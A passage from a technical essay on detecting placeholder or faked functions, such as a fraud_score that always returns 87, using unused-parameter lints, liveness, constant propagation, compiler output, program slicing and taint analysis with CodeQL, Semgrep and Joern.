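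These figures roughly indicate how many more findings a linter would report without the exemptions for signatures. In the tools repository, at least 60 of the original 86 findings went away. The number could be higher, because the new version also dropped some older exemptions, which could have added findings. The figures don't separate out findings from stubs. The number of those would depend on how much of a project was unfinished, and would be highest early on, when most functions are placeholders.

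A reviewer who suspects a function is fake can turn the exemptions off temporarily. LLVM's check has a strict mode that includes empty bodies, and *unparam* has a setting that includes exported functions. Using these settings once, on functions that are supposed to be finished, would produce fewer irrelevant warnings than leaving them on throughout development.

### How common unused parameters are

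The Shape of Code's blog post *Unused function parameters* (2011) counted 25,886 unused parameters out of 235,512 in C programs, about 11%. Of the 104,493 functions with more than one parameter, 16,643 (about 16%) had at least one that they didn't use. When neighbouring functions had an unused parameter in the same position, it often had the same name in both, and the functions' names seemed related. The author wondered whether these were groups of related functions that shared a parameter list. V8022 exempts this pattern by issuing no warning if a file contains several functions with similar unused parameters.

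Unused parameters are also common in Python. *The Prevalence of Code Smells in Machine Learning projects* (2021) reports 902 Pylint warnings for them, about 12 per project, and 986 for unused variables. *Comparing ML-Specific and General Python Code Smells Across Project Characteristics* (2026) lists the unused-parameter warning among the 20 most frequent that concern how code works rather than its style.

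These counts don't show what share of the unused parameters were defects. Donovan describes all 26 remaining findings in Go's tools repository as true positives, meaning that the parameters really were unused, not that the functions gave wrong results. Even a single case can be hard to judge. In 2018, a user of *unparam* reported to Go that one of its functions had ignored a parameter since October 2016, but wasn't sure this was a bug and asked whether the function should use the parameter or stop accepting it. Given the 11% base rate in C, an unused parameter alone is weak evidence that someone faked a function. The evidence is much stronger if the parameter is the only data from which the function could compute its answer.

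### Mentioned, live and contributing

A single mention of the parameter, such as the log line in the earlier fake, satisfies all of the unused-parameter rules. This version stores the count in a variable before logging it:

```python
def fraud_score(transactions):
    n = len(transactions)
    log.info("scoring %d transactions", n)
    return 87
```

A stricter check asks whether the program ever uses `n`. Compilers answer this with liveness analysis, in which a variable is live at some point in a program if a later statement may read its current value. The analysis works backwards through the function and applies one equation to each statement *s*:

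live before *s* = (live after *s* − variables that *s* assigns) ∪ variables that *s* reads

The minus sign removes variables from the set, because an assignment replaces whatever value they had before. Leaving out the names `log` and `len`, the analysis of the logging version goes like this:

| Statement, last to first | Live after | Live before |
|---|---|---|
| `return 87` | nothing | nothing |
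| `log.info("scoring %d transactions", n)` | nothing | `n` |
| `n = len(transactions)` | `n` | `transactions` |

A dead store is an assignment to a variable that is not live afterwards. Here the log call reads `n` after its assignment, so `n` is live and a dead-store check passes the function. Without the log call, the check would report the assignment. SonarSource's Java catalogue includes such a rule, "Unused assignments should be removed", and the Go compiler rejects functions with unused local variables. Deleting the dead assignment leaves only `return 87`, and an unused-parameter rule can then report the function if no exemption applies.

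Xie and Engler argue in *Using Redundancies to Find Errors* that an operation with no effect, such as a dead store, suggests a mistake, because programmers usually believe that each operation serves some purpose. Their five checkers for redundant code found many errors in large open-source projects. A fake is slightly different, since its redundant code may be there to look like work.

The log call uses `n`, but `n` does not affect the score. A parameter can therefore be used at three levels: the body mentions it, a later statement reads a value computed from it, or such a value contributes to the result.

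| Body of `fraud_score` | Mentioned | Live | Contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return 87` | no | no | no |
| `n = len(transactions); return 87` | yes | no | no |
| `n = len(transactions); log.info("%d", n); return 87` | yes | yes | no |
| `n = len(transactions); return min(100, n)` | yes | yes | yes |

A value can even be live without a log call if the code keeps feeding it back into itself:

```python
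def fraud_score(transactions):
    suspicious = 0
    for t in transactions:
        if t.amount > 5000:
            suspicious += 1
    return 87
```

The line `suspicious += 1` reads the old count to compute the new one. The next pass through the loop may then read the new count, so ordinary liveness analysis treats the variable as live and finds no dead store. Compiler researchers call such a variable faint because the program uses its value only to compute its next value. A stricter form of the analysis counts a read only if it helps compute something the program needs for another purpose.

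Rust's *only used in recursion* applies a similar idea to functions that call themselves. It belongs to Clippy, Rust's standard linter, and would report `spent` in this function:

```rust
fn fraud_score(rounds: u32, spent: u64) -> u32 {
    if rounds == 0 { 87 } else { fraud_score(rounds - 1, spent * 3 + 1) }
}
```

The rule starts at each mention of a parameter and moves outwards through the surrounding expression. It continues through arithmetic on ordinary numbers, so it can still track `spent` after the code multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Rust's tests include a parameter that goes through `(-a + 10) * 5` and still gets a warning. If the rule reaches a recursive call, it records which argument position the value enters. It reports a parameter if the value only goes back into the same position, or into other parameters that also have no use outside the recursion. The function above returns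 87 whenever it finishes, but the rule doesn't report `rounds`, because `rounds` controls when the recursion stops.

The rule ignores parameters that the body never mentions, since the Rust compiler already warns about those. It also ignores any parameter that the code passes to another function. A closure (a small unnamed function) that only adds 1 to `spent` prevents the warning, and so does a log call. To ignore the log call, an analysis has to work backwards from the return value and keep only the statements that can affect it, as program slicing does.

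## Following a constant through intermediate computation

Lint rules for constant returns look for a fixed answer that the code states outright. If the code calculates the answer from other fixed numbers, most of them find nothing. The number 87 doesn't appear anywhere in this version of the fake:

```python
def fraud_score(transactions):
    base = 90
    penalty = 6 // 2
    return base - penalty
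```

(The operator `//` divides and rounds down.) An unused-parameter rule could still report this function, but it would stop doing so if one log line mentioned `transactions`. Constant propagation works better here. It determines which variables must hold one known value at each point of a program. Compilers use it to make programs faster by doing calculations once, at compile time, instead of on every run. The same analysis can show that a function always returns 87.

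### Not yet known, constant, or not constant

Kildall's *A Unified Approach to Global Program Optimization* (1973) gave one of the first algorithms for following constants through a program. The algorithm attaches a pool of known constants to each point in the control-flow graph. Where two paths meet, it keeps only the constants in both pools, since the program could have arrived by either path.

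Wegman and Zadeck, in *Constant Propagation with Conditional Branches* (1991), recast this as a state for each variable. A variable is "not yet known" if the analysis has found no value for it so far. It is a constant, such as 90, if every value found so far is 90. Otherwise it is "not constant", which means that the analysis can't guarantee a single value. These states form a lattice, an ordered structure with "not yet known" at the top, all the constants side by side in the middle, and "not constant" at the bottom. Where paths join, the analysis merges the states:

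| One path | Other path | After the merge |
|---|---|---|
| not yet known | any state | the other path's state |
| 87 | 87 | 87 |
| 87 | 12 | not constant |
| not constant | any state | not constant |

A merge can only move a variable down the lattice, which has only two steps from top to bottom, so the analysis always finishes, even on programs with loops.

On the fake above, it goes like this:

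| Step | `transactions` | `base` | `penalty` | Return value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | not constant | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |
| `base = 90` | not constant | 90 | not yet known | not yet known |
| `penalty = 6 // 2` | not constant | 90 | 3 | not yet known |
| `return base - penalty` | not constant | 90 | 3 | 87 |

The parameter starts as "not constant" because a caller can pass any list. In the last row, both operands of the subtraction are constants, so the analysis does the subtraction itself, a step called constant folding.

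Wegman and Zadeck's method may miss some constants, but they prove that any value it reports as constant is the same on every possible execution. So if the merged return value is 87, the function ignores both `transactions` and every ambient input.

Loops need some care because paths also meet at the top of a loop. Kildall's example sets `a` to 1 and `c` to 0 before a loop. Each pass then sets `b` to 2, `d` to `a + b`, `e` to `b + c`, and `c` to 4, in that order. On the first pass `e` is 2. When the analysis returns to the top, `c` is 0 on one path and 4 on the other, so it drops `c` from the pool and can no longer treat `e` as constant. But `a` and `b` are the same on every pass, so `d` is always 3.

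### A branch that never runs

A fake can also include a real calculation that never runs:

```python
def fraud_score(transactions):
    use_model = False
    if use_model:
        score = min(100, len(transactions))
    else:
        score = 87
    return score
```

This gets past both the unused-parameter rules and the liveness check, since the body mentions `transactions` and a later statement appears to use it. Kildall's algorithm misses it too, because it makes no assumption about which way a branch goes. Wegman and Zadeck's sparse conditional constant propagation follows a branch only after finding that the program might take it:

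| Step | Kildall's algorithm | Sparse conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| `use_model = False` | `use_model` is False | `use_model` is False |
| `if use_model` | follows both branches | follows only `else` |
| `score = min(...)` | `score` is not constant | not visited, so `score` is not yet known |
| `score = 87` | `score` is 87 | `score` is 87 |
| paths join | not constant | 87 |
| `return score` | not constant | 87 |

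The method is called "sparse" because it sends each new value straight to the statements that use it, instead of through every statement in between. To make this possible, the compiler first gives each assignment its own variable name, so the two scores become `score1` and `score2`. Before the `return`, it adds a special assignment that selects the score from the branch the program took. This is called static single assignment form. In the worst case, the running time of Kildall's algorithm grows with the number of arrows in the control-flow graph times the square of the number of variables. Wegman and Zadeck expected the sparse version to take time roughly proportional to the size of the program.

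It might seem enough to alternate between finding constants and deleting dead branches, as many compilers did. This version shows why that can fail:

```python
def fraud_score(transactions):
    score = 87
    for t in transactions:
        if score != 87:
            score = t.amount
    return score
```

An analysis has to rule out the assignment inside the loop to show that `score` is always 87, but it can't rule out the assignment without first showing that `score` is always 87. Two separate passes fail because each needs the other's result. The combined algorithm starts by assuming that the assignment never runs. It reaches the condition with `score` equal to 87 and finds the condition false, so nothing contradicts the assumption.

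Wegman and Zadeck also describe how to take information from the comparison itself, which exposes a fake that calculates a real score and then overwrites it:

```python
def fraud_score(transactions):
    score = min(100, len(transactions))
    if score != 87:
        score = 87
    return score
```

If the program skips the second assignment, `score` must already have been 87. The analysis can represent this by adding an artificial assignment, `score = 87`, to that path. `score` is then 87 on both paths, so it is still 87 after they merge.

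GCC gained a sparse conditional constant propagation pass ten years after Wegman and Zadeck's paper. GCC (2001) illustrates the pass with a division routine from the compiler's own library, in which a flag starts at 0 and the first branch flips it. After that flip, the flag must be 1, so the compiler doesn't need to generate code to check its old value.

### Passing constants between functions

An author can also spread the arithmetic over several functions:

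```python
def starting_score():
    return 90

def discount(n):
    return n // 2

def fraud_score(transactions):
    return starting_score() - discount(6)
```

An analysis that looks at one function at a time has to treat the results of both calls as unknown. Copying each function's body into the places that call it solves this, but can make the program grow exponentially. *Interprocedural Constant Propagation* (Callahan, Cooper and colleagues, 1986) instead summarises each function with formulas. A jump function gives the value of an argument at a call in terms of the caller's parameters, and a return jump function gives the called function's return value in terms of its inputs. Here the return jump function is 90 for `starting_score` and `n // 2` for `discount`. Substituting 6 for `n` in the second gives 3, so `fraud_score` returns 87.

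Callahan and colleagues give an example program in which the main procedure passes 10, 100 and 1000 to a procedure named `joe`, which does some arithmetic and calls a third procedure twice. Without return jump functions, the analysis can't determine what the first call returns, so much of the arithmetic remains. With them, `joe` is reduced to a single statement that writes four constants.

But `joe` does not ignore its inputs, because it would write different numbers if the main procedure passed it different ones. Whole-program analysis finds values that are constant across the calls the program actually makes, whereas a function is input-independent only if its output is the same for every possible call. The difference matters because programs often pass fixed arguments. Wegman and Zadeck cite a study of a large sample of PL/I programs in which more than 24% of the parameters were literal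 constants. If the only call in a project is `fraud_score([])` in a demonstration script, a whole-program analysis could report that the honest version always returns 0. Someone looking for fakes should therefore mark `transactions` as "not constant" regardless of what the callers pass.

Callahan and colleagues proposed several kinds of jump function, from one that handles only constants visible at the call to one that stores whole expressions, but they had no measurements to choose between them. In later experiments, a fairly simple kind that tracks constants and parameters a function passes on unchanged gave the most benefit for the computation it required.

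LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, has an interprocedural version of the sparse conditional algorithm called IPSCCP. If IPSCCP finds that a function always returns 87, it can replace the result with 87 at each visible call. Another LLVM pass, dead-argument elimination, removes parameters that a function doesn't use and return values that no caller reads. Every call must be visible to this pass, since removing a parameter changes how callers pass the others. In C, this usually limits it to functions marked `static`, which other files can't call by name. An exported `fraud_score` keeps its unused parameter for the same reason that Go's analyser doesn't report one.

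### Algebraic simplification

Under the basic rules, an expression is "not constant" if any operand is "not constant", so plain constant propagation misses that `87 + 0 * len(transactions)` is always 87. Wegman and Zadeck make exceptions for logical operators, since `x or True` is true and `x and False` is false whatever `x` is. Algebraic simplification adds similar rules for arithmetic, and can replace both `x * 0` and `x - x` with 0 for integers.

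The rule for `x - x` applies only if both operands have the same value, and the lattice doesn't record that. Two variables can both be "not constant" and still be different. Suppose the code stores `len(transactions)` in `n` and again in `m`, then returns `87 + (n - m)`. A tool has to recognise that the two lengths are equal before it can cancel them. Kildall's algorithm does this by grouping expressions that have equal values. After `r = a + b`, it puts `r + x` and `(a + b) + x` in the same group.

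The rules are not safe for floating-point numbers, the format most computers use for fractions. The IEEE 754 standard includes infinity, negative zero, and NaN ("not a number"), the result of undefined operations such as infinity minus infinity.

| `x` | `x - x` | `x * 0` |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| −5.0 | 0 | −0 |
| infinity | NaN | NaN |
| NaN | NaN | NaN |

Negative zero compares equal to ordinary zero, but dividing 1 by it gives negative infinity instead of positive infinity. A compiler that follows the standard therefore can't replace `x * 0` with 0 unless it can rule out every other outcome.

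If a C version of `fraud_score` returned `87 + 0.0 * total` as a floating-point number, the compiler would normally keep the multiplication. This is correct because the function returns NaN if `total` is infinite, so its output does depend on its input. But every customer with a finite total gets 87. The option `-ffast-math` lets GCC and Clang assume that NaN and infinity don't occur and that the sign of zero doesn't matter, so they can reduce the expression to 87. A reviewer can use the option for this check even if the bank would never use it in production.

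### Where the analysis loses the constant

The lattice has one state per variable, so it can't record that two variables change together:

```python
def fraud_score(transactions):
    if len(transactions) > 3:
        base, penalty = 90, 3
    else:
        base, penalty = 97, 10
    return base - penalty
```

`base - penalty` is 87 on both branches. But at the merge, `base` could be 90 or 97 and `penalty` could be 3 or 10, so constant propagation marks both variables and their difference as "not constant". Symbolic execution, as in Sonar's rule for invariant returns, analyzes the two paths separately and finds 87 on both.

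The basic analysis can also miss a constant computed by a loop, even when the loop doesn't use the input. If `score` starts at 0 and a loop adds 3 to it 29 times, the result is always 87. The analysis merges 0 from before the loop with 3 from the end of the first pass and gets "not constant". It would have to run the loop 29 times or derive a formula for the total to find 87.

Collections and object fields are difficult for a different reason, which is that the analysis may not be able to determine which value an assignment changes. This happens when the code stores 90 in an array at a position calculated at run time. Wegman and Zadeck wrote that almost all optimising compilers of the time treated an assignment to an array as "not constant" unless the program always used fixed positions. Fields have a similar problem called aliasing, in which two names refer to the same object. If `a.score`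 is 87 and `a` and `b` might be the same customer record, then after the code sets `b.score` to 12, the analysis can no longer treat `a.score` as 87.

Library calls can also hide the constant. If a tool has neither the source code nor a summary of a library function, it has to assume that a call could return anything and change any variable the function can reach. In C, for example, after the program passes the address of `score` to an external logging function, the tool can no longer assume that `score` is constant. The tool also treats values from configuration files and databases as "not constant", because the program reads them only when it runs. Even if a settings file has contained 87 for years, someone could still edit it.

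Dynamic languages such as Python add further uncertainty because another module can assign a new value to `DEFAULT_SCORE`, or even replace `len`, while the program is running. The algebraic rules also depend on types, since in Python `0 * x` is an empty list if `x` is a list. A tool can recover some type information by propagating types along with values. Wegman and Zadeck's analysis does this for a Lisp loop and proves that the counter is always an integer. By contrast, Python's standard implementation replaces `6 // 2` with 3 when it compiles the function, but it doesn't carry the value of `base` from one line to the next.

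### Using a compiler as a detector

Optimising compilers for C combine these techniques with many others, so a reviewer can compile a suspicious function and look at what is left. Here is a C version of the fake with a loop that appears to examine the payments:

```c
int fraud_score(const int *amounts, int n) {
    int base = 90;
    int penalty = 6 / 2;
    int suspicious = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
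        if (amounts[i] > 5000)
            suspicious++;
    }
    return base - penalty + 0 * suspicious;
}
```

The command `gcc -O2 -S fraud.c` turns on optimisation and writes the result as assembly language, a readable form of the processor's instructions. On a 64-bit Intel or AMD machine, the expected output, apart from some lines of bookkeeping, is:

```
fraud_score:
    movl $87, %eax
    ret
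```

The first instruction puts 87 in the register (a storage slot in the processor) that holds the return value, and the second returns to the caller. The compiler folds `base - penalty` to 87 and `0 * suspicious` to 0. Nothing then uses `suspicious`, so the compiler deletes the loop. If the last line were `return suspicious`, the output would still contain a loop and a comparison with 5000.

The same check may also expose fakes that the basic lattice misses. GCC and Clang can often work out the final value of a simple counting loop, or do a subtraction separately for each branch, which would reveal the 87 in the loop and in the paired constants above. If the function writes a log line, the compiler has to keep the call to the logger, so the body won't shrink to two instructions. The reviewer should then check what the function puts in the return register after the call.

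A C compiler can also make a function constant when its source code isn't quite constant. For a signed integer `n`, the expression `n + 1 > n ? 87 : 12` gives 87 if `n + 1` is greater than `n` and 12 otherwise. The C standard doesn't define what happens when `n + 1` exceeds the largest value the type can hold, so the compiler may ignore that case and always return 87. Without optimisation, the same function might return 12 for the largest integer. This seldom matters for a fraud score, but it is a reason to read the source before accusing anyone.

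The compiler also needs access to the code of the helper functions. If `starting_score` is in another file, the compiler normally has only the call, not the function's body. Link-time optimisation, which optimises across files when the final program is assembled, can make the body available.

### What compilers miss

A function may be constant even if the compiler does not shrink it. *Finding Missed Compiler Optimizations by Differential Testing* (Barany, 2018) compares the output of several C compilers on generated programs. One example returns `q + (p % 6) / 9`. The remainder `p % 6` is always between −5 and 5, so C's integer division by 9 gives zero and the function returns `q`. Clang still generated instructions for the whole calculation. If `q` were 87, the function would always return 87, but its compiled code would still appear to depend on `p`.

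The three-state lattice cannot represent "between −5 and 5". An analysis can track ranges instead, but as Wegman and Zadeck point out, a lattice of ranges may have infinitely many levels, so the argument that the analysis must finish no longer applies. Compilers also rely on lists of rewrite rules, and some inputs cancel in ways that no rule covers. A solver may still prove that the result is constant in those cases.

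*Finding Missed Optimizations through the Lens of Dead Code Elimination* (2022) describes a more systematic search for such gaps. The method puts a marker in each block of a program and runs the program to see which blocks never execute. If a marker from one of those blocks is still in the compiled code, the compiler has failed to prove that the block is dead.

Mature compilers still miss many optimisations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Evidence of Further Optimization*, applied LLVM's own analyses to code from 219 real projects that LLVM had already optimised, and found 31,616 missed opportunities to improve it further. They reported 25 issues from these, and LLVM's developers have confirmed or patched 20. Constant propagation itself also has gaps. Aigner (2024), in *Lazy Sparse Conditional Constant Propagation in the Sea of Nodes*, describes adding a version of the sparse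 conditional algorithm to GraalVM, a compiler used mainly for Java. The algorithm found constants and unreachable branches that GraalVM had missed, and made the benchmark programs 1.4% faster on average.

*Refined Input, Degraded Output* (Theodoridis and Su, 2024) found that giving a compiler more precise information can make it produce worse code. It reports 59 such cases in GCC and LLVM, of which developers have confirmed or fixed 55. *Shoot Yourself in the Foot* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines efficient source code that prevents the compiler from optimising it well. It reports 53 defects in LLVM and 18 in GCC, of which 37 and 17 have been confirmed or fixed. A programmer could therefore defeat the detector by accident, by writing the same arithmetic in a different way.

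These figures cover missed optimisations of many kinds, so they don't give the share of constant functions that a compiler fails to reduce. They do suggest trying more than one compiler, since it is enough for either GCC or Clang to reduce `fraud_score` to 87. If neither does, that is weaker evidence that the calculation is real. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Missed Peephole Optimizations* (2025) notes that comparing compilers can't reveal an optimisation that none of them has. A fake that needs such an optimisation will look like a real calculation in every compiler's output.

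## Tracking data from a parameter to the return value

Constant propagation only exposes a fake if the analysis can calculate the answer. This version takes part of its answer from a settings file:

```python
def fraud_score(transactions):
    base = settings.read("base_score")
    n = len(transactions)
    total = sum(t.amount for t in transactions)
    log.info("%d transactions, total %d", n, total)
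    penalty = 3
    score = base - penalty
    return score
```

If the file contains 90, every customer gets a score of 87, but constant propagation marks `base` and the result as "not constant". The function also reads the transactions and logs two figures about them, so it passes the unused-parameter rules and the liveness check even though neither figure goes into the score. An analysis can detect this without computing the score, by tracing each value back to the values it came from.

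### Data dependence

In the fake above, `score = base - penalty` has to run after `penalty = 3`, or it would use the wrong penalty. *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization* (Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren, 1987) defines a data dependence between two statements as existing if reversing their order could give a variable the wrong value. The relevant case here is a statement that may read a value assigned by an earlier one.

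To find these pairs, a tool computes reaching definitions. A definition is an assignment to a variable. It reaches a later point if the program can get there without assigning to the same variable again. The analysis works forwards and applies one equation to each statement *s*:

reaching after *s* = (reaching before *s* − other definitions of the variables that *s* assigns) ∪ definitions in *s*

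Where two paths join, the analysis keeps the definitions from both, since the program could have taken either path. Take this fragment:

```python
    score = min(100, len(transactions))
    if DEMO_MODE:
        score = 87
    return score
```

Both assignments reach the `return`, so the result may depend on `transactions`. Without the `if`, `score = 87` always runs and overwrites the earlier value. Only 87 then reaches the `return`, so the real calculation no longer affects the result.

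Ferrante and colleagues use reaching definitions to build the program dependence graph. They designed it to help compilers find operations that can run in parallel. Its nodes are statements and branch conditions. A data dependence arrow runs from each assignment to every statement that may read its value, and a control dependence arrow runs from each branch condition to the statements it controls. A control-flow graph puts all statements in a fixed order, whereas the dependence graph keeps only the ordering that the calculation needs. In the settings-file fake, no chain of data dependences connects `total` to `score`, so a compiler could schedule their calculations in parallel. The missing connection also shows a reviewer that the work on the transactions contributes nothing to the score.

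### Slicing backwards from the return

Weiser (1984), in *Program Slicing*, describes a way to extract only the statements that can affect a chosen value. He had found in an earlier study that experienced programmers do this in their heads while debugging. The user picks a statement and one or more variables, which together form the slicing criterion. Here the criterion is `return score` and the variable `score`. The algorithm then works backwards and keeps a set of relevant variables. If a statement *s* assigns a relevant variable, *s* goes into the slice and

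relevant before *s* = (relevant after *s* − variables that *s* assigns) ∪ variables that *s* reads

If *s* assigns no relevant variable, the set stays the same. Liveness analysis uses almost the same equation but applies it to every statement. In slicing, a log call that assigns nothing relevant has no effect on the set:

| Statement, last to first | Relevant after | Relevant before | In the slice |
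|---|---|---|---|
| `return score` | nothing | `score` | yes |
| `score = base - penalty` | `score` | `base`, `penalty` | yes |
| `penalty = 3` | `base`, `penalty` | `base` | yes |
| `log.info(...)` | `base` | `base` | no |
| `total = sum(...)` | `base` | `base` | no |
| `n = len(transactions)` | `base` | `base` | no |
| `base = settings.read(...)` | `base` | nothing | yes |

At the start of the function, `transactions` is not in the set. This is what is left:

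```python
def fraud_score(transactions):
    base = settings.read("base_score")
    penalty = 3
    score = base - penalty
    return score
```

The slice runs and returns the same score as the original. `transactions` no longer appears after the first line, so even a simple unused-parameter rule would report the parameter.

In functions with branches, Weiser's algorithm also adds the conditions that decide whether the statements in the slice run, then everything those conditions depend on, repeating until it finds nothing new. Ottenstein and Ottenstein (1984), in *The Program Dependence Graph in a Software Development Environment*, showed that, given a dependence graph, a tool can produce a slice in time proportional to the graph's size by starting at the `return` and following the arrows backwards.

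Weiser tried his method on 19 compilers that students had written, each with 500 to 900 executable statements. He took a slice for every statement that wrote output and found an average of about nine statements per program that were in no slice. Most were stubs that returned immediately, or loops that computed statistics the program never wrote out. The students probably weren't faking anything, but an author might add the same kind of loop to make a fake function appear to do real work.

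A slice can include too much. Weiser showed that no algorithm can always find the smallest slice, because that would solve the halting problem. A slice can also grow when the source of an external routine is unavailable, because Weiser's method then assumes that the routine may read and change any external variable. Suppose the `settings.read` line came after the log call. Without the source of `log.info`, the tool can't rule out that the call used `n` and `total` to change the stored setting, so the slice has to include the log call and therefore `transactions`.

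### Sources, sinks and steps

Security tools do a similar search at scale, called taint analysis. The user marks sources, such as text from a web form, and sinks, which are places where that data could do harm, such as a database command. The tool then looks for a path from a source to a sink. To find functions that ignore their input, a reviewer can use the parameter as the source and the return value as the sink.

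Two widely used tools are CodeQL, which GitHub maintains, and Semgrep, from the company of the same name. CodeQL stores a program in a database that users search with queries, while Semgrep's rules are patterns that resemble the code they match.

| | CodeQL | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
| Source | `isSource` | `pattern-sources` |
| Sink | `isSink` | `pattern-sinks` |
| Where to stop tracking | `isBarrier` | `pattern-sanitizers` |
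| Extra steps | `isAdditionalFlowStep` | `pattern-propagators` (paid version) |
| Tracking across functions | global data flow | paid version |
| Call to an unknown library function | passes nothing on | passes taint from the arguments to the result |

CodeQL distinguishes ordinary data flow tracking, which follows a value only while it stays the same, from taint tracking. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* gives the example `y = x + 1`. Ordinary data flow tracking from `x` stops there because `y` has a different value, but taint tracking continues because `y` is computed from `x`. A fraud score is never the same value as a list of transactions, so the search needs taint tracking.

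For library functions, CodeQL relies on summaries, which describe how data passes through a call. GitHub's *Customizing Library Models for Python* shows a summary for `sorted` that specifies that taint passes from the first argument to the return value. A summary can also specify that the call preserves the value itself.

The query below is a sketch in CodeQL for Python. It follows the structure in GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in Python*, except that it lists functions for which CodeQL finds no path:

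```ql
import python
import semmle.python.dataflow.new.DataFlow
import semmle.python.dataflow.new.TaintTracking

module ParamToReturn implements DataFlow::ConfigSig {
  predicate isSource(DataFlow::Node n) {
    n instanceof DataFlow::ParameterNode
  }
  predicate isSink(DataFlow::Node n) {
    exists(Return r | n.asExpr() = r.getValue())
  }
}

module Flow = TaintTracking::Global<ParamToReturn>;

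from Function f
where
  exists(f.getArg(0)) and
  exists(Return r | r.getScope() = f and exists(r.getValue())) and
  not exists(DataFlow::ParameterNode p, DataFlow::Node v, Return r |
    p.getParameter() = f.getArg(_) and
    r.getScope() = f and
    v.asExpr() = r.getValue() and
    Flow::flow(p, v)
  )
select f, "No path from any parameter to the return value."
```

The module marks every parameter as a source and every returned expression as a sink. The last part of the query selects functions that have at least one parameter and return something, but for which CodeQL finds no path from any parameter to any returned value. In a method, `self` (the object the method belongs to) counts as a parameter, so a reviewer who wants to treat object fields as ambient inputs needs to exclude it. The query also doesn't list a function that uses its `currency` parameter but ignores its `transactions`,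 because finding such functions requires checking each parameter separately.

Semgrep reports only paths that exist, so a reviewer looking for functions without one would need a rule that lists all functions with a return value and another that finds the paths, and would then subtract the second list from the first. The paid version has "at-exit" sinks that can match `return` statements, but according to Semgrep's *Advanced taint analysis techniques*, such a sink produces a finding if any tainted variable reaches that location, even if the statement is `return 0`. Since the parameter is itself tainted, the rule could report a path for a function that only returns 87. An ordinary sink on the returned expression avoids this.

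### When the finding is that no path exists

A security team acts on paths that a tool finds, while someone looking for fakes acts on paths that it doesn't find. This reverses the effect of each kind of error:

| | Searching for vulnerabilities | Searching for fakes |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misses a real flow | missed vulnerability | honest function on the list |
| The tool adds a flow that isn't real | false alarm | fake left off the list |

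A tool must over-approximate all data flows to avoid wrongly listing functions whose outputs do depend on their inputs. Security tools don't do this because it would produce too many false alarms. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026) studies CodeQL's taint tracking, which propagates nothing through a call that has no summary. It describes this rule as a deliberate tradeoff that misses some real flows to gain precision and handle larger programs.

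This honest function shows the cost:

```python
import riskmodel

def fraud_score(transactions):
    return riskmodel.predict(transactions)
```

Suppose `riskmodel` is a library with no summary in CodeQL. As Tweag (2025) explains in a CodeQL tutorial, the tool doesn't inspect the source code of a project's dependencies, so users have to model them. CodeQL therefore finds no path through `predict`, and the query lists the function even though its one line does exactly what the bank asked for. A summary in GitHub's format fixes this:

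```yaml
- ["riskmodel", "Member[predict]", "Argument[0]", "ReturnValue", "taint"]
```

Semgrep's default would have handled this call, because it assumes that an unknown function passes taint from its arguments to its result. But it has a similar gap elsewhere:

```python
def fraud_score(transactions):
    merchants = set()
    for t in transactions:
        merchants.add(t.merchant)
    return min(100, len(merchants))
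```

This score is the number of different merchants, up to 100. The call `s.add(x)` puts `x` into the set `s`, but according to Semgrep's documentation, the tool does not carry taint from `x` to `s` unless the user supplies a propagator for `add`. Without one, the taint stops at that line and the set appears clean. In a security scan, the same gap could hide a dangerous input.

Settings that reduce false alarms in security work can also add honest functions to the list. Semgrep's `taint_assume_safe_numbers` option treats numbers as never carrying taint. This suits a team looking for malicious text, but `fraud_score` returns an integer, so with this option every honest version could appear to ignore its transactions.

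An invented flow has the opposite effect. Here the fake puts a real count and a fixed score in the same list:

```python
def fraud_score(transactions):
    results = [0, 0]
    results[0] = len(transactions)
    results[1] = 87
    return results[1]
```

The function always returns 87, but many analyses treat a list as a single unit, so the count in the first position taints the whole list, including the 87. Ferrante and colleagues did the same with arrays in 1987, treating an assignment to one element as an assignment to the entire array. According to GitHub's documentation, CodeQL does not track where in a list a value is, although its models can specify a position in a tuple or a key in a dictionary. The paid version of Semgrep can distinguish some fixed positions, but not positions the program calculates as it runs.

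A false alarm in security can still describe a real data flow. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) sorted 500 confirmed false positives in Java by their main cause. In 36.6% of them, CodeQL had missed a condition on the path or a step that made the data safe. Another 29.4% were in a harmless execution context, and 27.6% involved a missing model of which data was trustworthy. If harmless data reaches a command, the alarm is false, but the command still depends on the data, so many of these cases would be correct results in a search for dependence. For the same reason, `isBarrier` should stay empty in a search for fakes, because a value still depends on the input after the program has checked or cleaned it.

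### How often the tools miss a flow

Baker Effendi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Language Agnostic Taint Tracking using Explicit Data Dependencies*, compared CodeQL and Semgrep with Joern, an open-source platform to which they contributed a new taint-tracking engine. Their Python benchmark has 40 cases with a real flow and 34 without one. The last column below reverses their results, and gives the share of "no path" answers that were wrong:

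| Tool | Real flows missed, of 40 | Flows invented, of 34 | Wrong "no path" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joern | 11 | 12 | 11 of 33 (33%) |
| CodeQL | 17 | 5 | 17 of 46 (37%) |
| Semgrep | 25 | 10 | 25 of 49 (51%) |

The percentages would differ in an ordinary project, because the benchmark consists of small artificial tests and its share of cases without a flow affects the last column. The researchers also used 2024 versions of CodeQL and Semgrep, and they were evaluating an engine they had built. Still, a reviewer would take a considerable risk by accusing an author on the basis of one "no path" answer from any of the three tools.

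Baker Effendi and colleagues consider CodeQL the reliable choice for security work in dynamic languages if precision matters most. It reported the fewest false flows in this comparison. Someone looking for functions whose outputs ignore their inputs may prefer Joern, which missed the fewest real flows. Joern assumes that an unknown call can pass every input to every output, and lets the user rule out particular flows later. Even with this over-approximation of library calls, it missed 11 real flows, so its "no path" results do not prove that no flow exists.

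### From a missing path to an accusation

Suppose the query lists `fraud_score`. It is tempting to conclude that the output ignores the input and that the function is therefore a fake. This argument relies on three premises:

1. The tool models every flow from the parameter to the return value.
2. Nothing relevant to the answer arrives as ambient input.
3. The task required the result to depend on the parameter.

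Only the claim that the output ignores the input depends on the premise about modelled flows. Concluding from that claim that the function is a fake requires the other two premises.

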